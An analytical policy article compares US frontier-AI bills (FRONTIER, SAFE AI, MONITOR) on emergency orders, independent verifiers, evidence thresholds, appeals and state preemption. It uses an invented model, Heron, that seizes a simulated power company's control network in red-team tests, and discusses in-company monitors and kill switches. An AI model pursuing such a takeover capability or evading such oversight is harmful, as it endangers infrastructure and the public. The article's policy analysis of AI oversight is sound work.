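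Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes how the Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after an IVO reports an "imminent catastrophic risk", which it must do within 72 hours. The Secretary can first issue a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary judgement and lasts up to 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

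The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary narrow an order so that it restricts a model only for particular users or purposes, or only until the developer adds certain safeguards. An official worried about hacking could leave the model available to hospitals and banks, which the officials who blocked Fable 5 did not manage to do at first.

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that backs the bill, told Capitol Releases that the answer was a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". The July text makes them less accountable in one respect, because after a catastrophe victims could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury, and would have to show wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence". The main risk to the IVO would be losing its licence, which could happen if a model it had verified turned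 out to have inadequate protection. It would keep the licence if it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix. IVOs would therefore have a strong reason to report doubtful cases rather than hide them, but the Secretary might receive many warnings about models that were fine.

### SAFE and MONITOR

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act is at an earlier stage. Three representatives, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline on 19 November and are still taking advice on the text. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Maloy wants companies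 to show that they have done due diligence before a system goes into wide use, and she wants outsiders to check their work.

SAFE differs most clearly from FRONTIER by setting a minimum and letting states go further. It would let states adopt the independent testing and shutdown power that California's officials have recommended, while FRONTIER would probably rule out at least the testing.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The news release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes it as oversight of the most advanced and dangerous AI development, so it covers work done well before a model is released. In September, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks, and wanted a law requiring every company to have them, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford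 to Sit on its Hands*. Such monitors would resemble METR's team at Anthropic, except that the company couldn't ask them to leave.

| | Present system | OpenAI's blueprint | FRONTIER Act (July) | SAFE AI Act (outline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or checks? | The developer; others by agreement | CAISI, plus certified private assessors | The developer, a yearly auditor and, for the largest, an IVO | The developer, with an outside check |
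| At what stage? | Mostly before release | Before release, with regular checks on internal use | Throughout, including internal use | Before wide use |
| Against which standard? | The developer's own | "Severe risk", which OpenAI doesn't define | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | The developer's safety framework |
| Who can stop a model? | Commerce, through export controls | Nobody | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | The federal government, in an emergency |
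| When would duties begin? | They are voluntary | Testing starts once CAISI is ready | Frameworks and audits after one year | Sponsors are still writing the bill |
| What happens to state law? | It applies | Overridden on the same risks | Overridden on audits, transparency and incident reports | States can go further |

### One model under each regime

Suppose a developer has trained a model called Heron. The company earned $30 billion over the past three years and spent $40 billion on AI, so it would count as very large under FRONTIER. Three weeks before launch, Heron takes over a simulated power company's control network in 6 of 10 attempts with its safeguards off. With the safeguards on, an outside tester gets Heron to do this in 1 of 50 attempts. The developer thinks a new filter will solve the problem.

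No federal law currently requires the company to tell anyone about the weakness. If it has an agreement with CAISI and hands over the model in time, CAISI's testers may find the weakness themselves. The NSA may learn about it if the company asks whether Heron is a covered frontier model. Neither agency can order a delay. The Commerce Department could use export controls, but only if somebody senior enough heard about the weakness. The public would probably read a summary on launch day.

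Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would have to test Heron and might recommend holding it back until somebody had checked the filter. The company could launch anyway, but it would have to publish the recommendation and explain why it hadn't followed it. The embarrassment might be enough to make a company with large business customers wait. But if CAISI ran out of time, Heron could go on sale before any outsider had checked the filter.

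Under FRONTIER, the IVO could ask for the results straight away. If it judged the risk imminent, the Secretary would learn of it within 72 hours and could stop the launch, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. If the IVO thought the safeguards were poor but the danger wasn't imminent, it would recommend improvements. In that case, nobody would have to decide whether Heron was fit to launch, which is the gap Sexton identified.

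SAFE would add an outside check before wide use, and the government could intervene if it considered the danger serious and immediate. A state with a stricter law could also act. If MONITOR follows Schiff's September suggestion, a monitor inside the company could see the first worrying result at about the same time as the staff and would report it. Under Third Way's plan, Heron would have to pass a safety review before launch. Under Anthropic's June plan, the government could block the launch if Heron failed a test.

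The outcome changes if Heron belongs to a research company that has spent $4 billion but earned only $30 million. FRONTIER's higher tiers cover only companies with both high revenue and high spending, so this company would need no safety framework, yearly auditor or IVO. It would have to publish a report when it released Heron, and report any critical incident. If it kept Heron in-house and nothing went wrong, the government might never hear about the test. The Secretary could still issue an emergency order, since that power covers every frontier developer, but would first have to know of a reason to issue one.

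The revenue test protects start-ups, which addresses one of David Sacks's complaints. But a company that spends billions of dollars training models isn't a start-up in the usual sense, and spending is a much better sign of danger than revenue. Congress could instead apply the framework and audit rules to any developer above the spending threshold.

### How sure should officials be?

FRONTIER defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Under a literal reading, the risk has to be present, but the disaster itself could be years away. A judge might well read "imminent" more strictly. If Congress means that harm must be likely within weeks, it should write that into the definition.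 Otherwise, the emergency power could cover many capable models.

The definition is stricter about causes. For weapons, including cyber weapons, the model must provide help that isn't publicly available. Anthropic found that eight other models could complete the exploit task behind the Fable 5 directive, so under this definition the government would have struggled to justify an order on that evidence alone.

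The power to block a model would be useless if a government body had to wait for certainty, but acting on weak evidence would block many safe models. Suppose 2 models in 100 are dangerous, and a test catches 80 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of the safe ones. It would flag about six safe models for each dangerous one it caught. If a 45-day delay costs each company $200 million, delays to safe models would cost about $1.2 billion for each dangerous model stopped. That is more than the damage from a disaster barely over the bill's $1 billion threshold, but far less than the damage from a pandemic.

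These invented numbers suggest that officials should need less evidence for a short pause than for a long one, and less when the possible harm is larger. FRONTIER's two stages require less evidence for a short pause but not for a larger harm, since a billion-dollar cyberattack and an engineered plague trigger the same power.

Heron shows how hard it can be to decide when an order should end. Suppose the company installs its filter and the tester then fails in all 50 attempts. By the rule of thumb for repeated failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 6 per cent. The company would reasonably ask in advance how many failed attempts would be enough to end the order. The July bill helps by requiring each order to state the conditions for lifting it.

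### Appeals and speed

A developer that received an order would have far more recourse than Anthropic had in June. It could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that it could go to the federal district court in Washington and then to the appeals court. It could also ask the Secretary to lift the order and get an answer within 14 days.

But Anthropic got the Fable 5 controls lifted in 18 days by negotiating, while a provisional order can last 45 days. Companies might often find it quicker to accept what officials asked for than to appeal, even when they had a good case. The hearing would still matter, because both sides would negotiate knowing the government might lose.

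The 72-hour deadline runs from when the IVO decides that the risk is imminent, so a cautious auditor could spend three weeks deciding after it sees a worrying result. The Secretary has no deadline for responding to the warning. A better rule might require the IVO to pass on any result above an agreed level of seriousness within 72 hours and give its full judgement later.

An order also works only if the company can carry it out. A separate bill, described in the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. That would be useful for models that run on a company's own servers, but the government could block open-weight models only before their release.

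### Could a president misuse the power?

The July bill gives the final decision to the Commerce Secretary, a member of the president's cabinet. The Secretary appoints a new Under Secretary for AI Security and has to consult that official, but doesn't need their agreement.

The evidence rules also leave a loophole. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before a final finding only "if the Secretary has published methods" that bear on it, so a Secretary who never publishes any can skip the assessment. A provisional order doesn't require one at all. Congress could close the loophole by requiring CAISI to assess the model within the first 45 days and publish a summary.

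Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days, but the bill requires the Secretary to publish only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. A company could therefore spend weeks under a provisional order that the public had never seen. There are sometimes good security reasons to withhold an order, but a short notice that it exists would reveal little.

Officials could also misuse the power by doing nothing. An IVO's warning goes to the Secretary "for consideration", so a Secretary friendly with the developer could ignore it. Requiring a written answer to every warning, with a copy to Congress, would make favouritism and neglect easier to spot.

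FRONTIER would still limit political interference more than current law does. Its emergency order would be the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so a future administration couldn't use export controls for that purpose to avoid the hearing. It might cite a different purpose, such as keeping a model away from a foreign rival, and a court would then have to decide whether that was its real purpose.

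### How long can the duties wait?

Regulators and developers need some time to prepare for new rules. FRONTIER would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write its main regulations, and developers a year to publish frameworks and hire compliance auditors. If Congress passed SAFE in June 2027 and delayed most of its duties for 18 months, those duties would begin in December 2028. A company matching Anthropic's 2026 pace would release about nine models in the meantime.

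A long delay is easiest to justify for outside audits, because there are too few qualified auditors and the standards are immature. It is much harder to justify for duties that companies already know how to perform. Khan considers transparency reports the most ready part of OpenAI's plan, since the leading developers already publish them and California's law provides a template. Incident reporting could also start early, though Khan warns that the definitions may take years to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but the definition of what companies had to report was still unsettled in June 2026.

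Delay does more damage if Congress also preempts state laws. Khan fears that Congress will override those laws quickly and take years to build the federal replacement. FRONTIER's summary describes a ban on "new" state obligations, but also lists the existing California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If the ban covered those laws and took effect on the day the bill passed, developers could spend up to a year with no legal duty to publish a safety framework, which California already requires. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state rule in force until the matching federal one begins.
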